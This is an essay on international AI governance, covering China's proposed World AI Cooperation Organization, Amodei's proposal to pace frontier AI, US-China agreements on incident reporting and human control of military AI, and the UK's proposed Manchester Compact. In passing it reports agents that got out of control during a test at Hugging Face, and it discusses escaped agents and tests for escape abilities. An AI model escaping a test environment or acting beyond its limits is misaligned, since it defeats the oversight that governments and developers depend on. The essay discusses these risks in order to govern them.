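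In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to many developing countries, which want access to AI at least as much as they want protection from it.

An earlier Chinese initiative, from 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control. It also opposes dividing countries by ideology and says that anyone who supplies AI abroad must strictly obey local law. Obeying local law is an ordinary commercial duty, but in a country that bans criticism of its rulers, it requires foreign suppliers to censor their chatbots' answers. An organisation founded on that principle could do useful work on accidents and training, but it would be a poor place to decide what AI may say.

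The American refusal makes this problem worse. If Washington stays out of all global forums, China will have more influence over their rules.

### Slowing down while holding China back

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants democracies to coordinate first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His two main reasons, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had just shown at Hugging Face how far a test can get out of control. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

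He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with other countries, including China.

Amodei pairs the slowdown with measures to keep China behind. He supports limits on its access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines, better protection against theft, and action against companies that train on the outputs of American models without permission. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules.

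There is a sound argument for combining a slowdown with limits on China's access to chips. A slowdown by American companies alone would let others catch up, and the American government would be unlikely to support it. Fewer chips in China would let the slowdown last longer.

Chinese state media saw the proposal as an attempt to keep China weak. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newspaper Global Times called it an effort to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". This criticism overlooks Amodei's last step, which includes China. But he would be asking Beijing to accept rules that others had written, after years of restrictions on its chips. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, though that does not make its argument wrong.

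Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how slightly better models would lead to military domination, and why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI that powerful. These objections are fair, but they weaken the case for seeking a permanent lead more than the case for keeping a temporary one during negotiations.

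A chip restriction with published conditions for ending it could help bring China into an agreement. China would have a reason to join if members offered to lift the restriction once China accepted the same tests and inspections as everyone else.

The plan also met resistance in Washington, where President Trump rejected a slowdown, although the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay, Alberto reports. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to principles for legislation, including independent evaluators, audits and measures to manage the pace of development.

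### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

While the Security Council was debating global governance, Trump and Xi Jinping made a much narrower agreement during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese release in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) describe the agreement in almost the same terms.

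This channel is close to the 1963 teletype link, and it needs no agreement about rights. Its value depends on details that neither text supplies. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. A government also needs its own companies to tell it what happened before it can explain that stray AI agents were not an attack.

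Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act on its own in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

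It is unclear how much further the understanding goes, because "any military decision" would cover a drone choosing its own target, but "major military actions" might not. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that in September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi on the need to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military commitment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Nobody has proposed a way to verify it, and verification would be difficult because a weapon that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't.

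The same week showed the limits of this cooperation. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and two Chinese ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. At the summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). But he also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together. He seems to object more to an authority over the United States than to a bargain he makes himself.

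The US and Chinese militaries have been working on similar arrangements. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air in Shanghai later that month. They are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow. As with the naval rules of 1972, both sides gain from avoiding a collision, whatever they think of each other's government.

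### The plans for Miami and Manchester

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their trade truce ends on 10 January, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). If the truce collapses, the AI channel could suffer unless the two leaders keep it separate from trade.

Britain will then take over the G20 presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four proposed safeguards. Humans would keep control of AI systems, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check how companies manage those risks, and the public would share the benefits.

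Smout and Piper report in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* that Burnham has said "elected governments" must shape the future of AI. The G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, where voters cannot replace the government. According to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, British officials have spoken of something like a coalition of the willing, but they would still need American and Chinese consent. The proposed safeguards are compatible with many kinds of government, so Britain could get further by promoting them without requiring countries to be democratic.

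The American government is concentrating on its own companies. On 3 December it met six signatories of its voluntary accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of the month and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Comparable Chinese audits could give the two governments something concrete to exchange without either having to accept an international regulator.

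### How safety cooperation can damage rights

Governments that agree on "AI safety" may not mean the same thing. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, including the security of the political system. A 2024 Chinese technical standard set a test for generative AI of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks was content that violates "core socialist values". If countries recognised each other's safety tests without reading them, a model might fail for describing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. An agreement should therefore name the dangerous abilities that its tests cover, such as designing a virus or escaping from a test environment, and explicitly exclude political opinions.

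Governments can also turn shared monitoring tools against their own people. Risse recounts that Chinese authorities in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, predictive policing and compulsory phone software to track a Muslim minority, and that UN human rights bodies have said the abuses there may be crimes against humanity. In 2019, the Carnegie Endowment counted 75 countries that used AI surveillance technology. Chinese companies supplied 63 of them and American companies 32, so democracies also sell such tools. Risse misreports the study as finding Chinese technology in at least 75 countries.

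A secret police force would have little use for a device that counts the chips in a data centre. It would have much more use for software that scans users' requests for signs of bomb-making, because an official can change the list of suspicious words. Members should share tools like the chip counter freely and keep tools like the scanner out of the agreement.

Democracies can also misuse the language of rights. A government may call its rival authoritarian mainly to protect its own companies or keep a military lead, even if the accusation is true. One check is whether it applies the same rule to its friends. A ban on selling chips to states that use AI for mass surveillance would look more sincere if it also covered a friendly monarchy. The American government's credibility suffered when the Pentagon punished Anthropic after the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans.

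### What rivals can agree on

Rival states can agree much more easily on rules about machines and companies than on rules that require officials to identify individuals or judge what people say.

| Subject | Possible without agreeing on rights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contacts and incident reports | Yes | Reports can describe systems and damage without naming users |
| Human control of major weapons | Yes, as a promise | Both sides fear an accidental war, but neither can easily check |
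| Tests for hacking, biological and escape abilities | Yes | A closed list of dangers can leave out political content |
| Protecting models from theft | Mostly | Locks and encryption are neutral, but vetting staff can become discrimination |
| Counting chips and limiting large training runs | Mostly | Inspectors can examine equipment and leave users' data alone |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | No | Witnesses may need protection from their own government |
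| Bans on research | No | Officials decide what scientists may study and publish |
| Scanning users' requests | No | Governments disagree about privacy and which requests are suspicious |
| Disinformation and harmful content | No | Governments disagree about what people may say |
| AI for policing and surveillance | No | Some members regard as public order what others regard as repression |

The first five subjects are enough for a useful agreement. Members could use it to warn governments about escaped agents, reveal dangerous abilities before release and keep the largest training runs within a limit. None of that requires China to allow a free press, or the United States to accept Chinese ideas about sovereignty. The agreement should forbid members from using its information to prosecute anyone for speech or political activity. A dictatorship might break that rule, so the reports should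 contain as little personal information as possible.

Whistleblowing is the most serious omission. China's government is unlikely to let its scientists report violations freely to foreigners, and the United States has long prosecuted people who leak its military secrets. Individual democracies can still offer asylum to scientists who expose a forbidden project, without the other members' permission. But probably not many will come forward, since a scientist who escapes may leave a family behind. Inspectors in closed countries would therefore have to rely more on tracking chips, electricity use and satellite images, and the authority should set its training limits at a level those methods can check.

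States need separate treaties to protect rights, because a safety agreement that leaves rights out can't improve them. States committed to rights could use the Council of Europe's AI treaty to restrict surveillance and censorship at home, and extend it to private companies and national security. They could also refuse to sell surveillance tools to repressive governments while still exchanging incident reports with them. Western governments signed missile treaties with Moscow while continuing to ask about Yuri Orlov, an imprisoned Soviet dissident.
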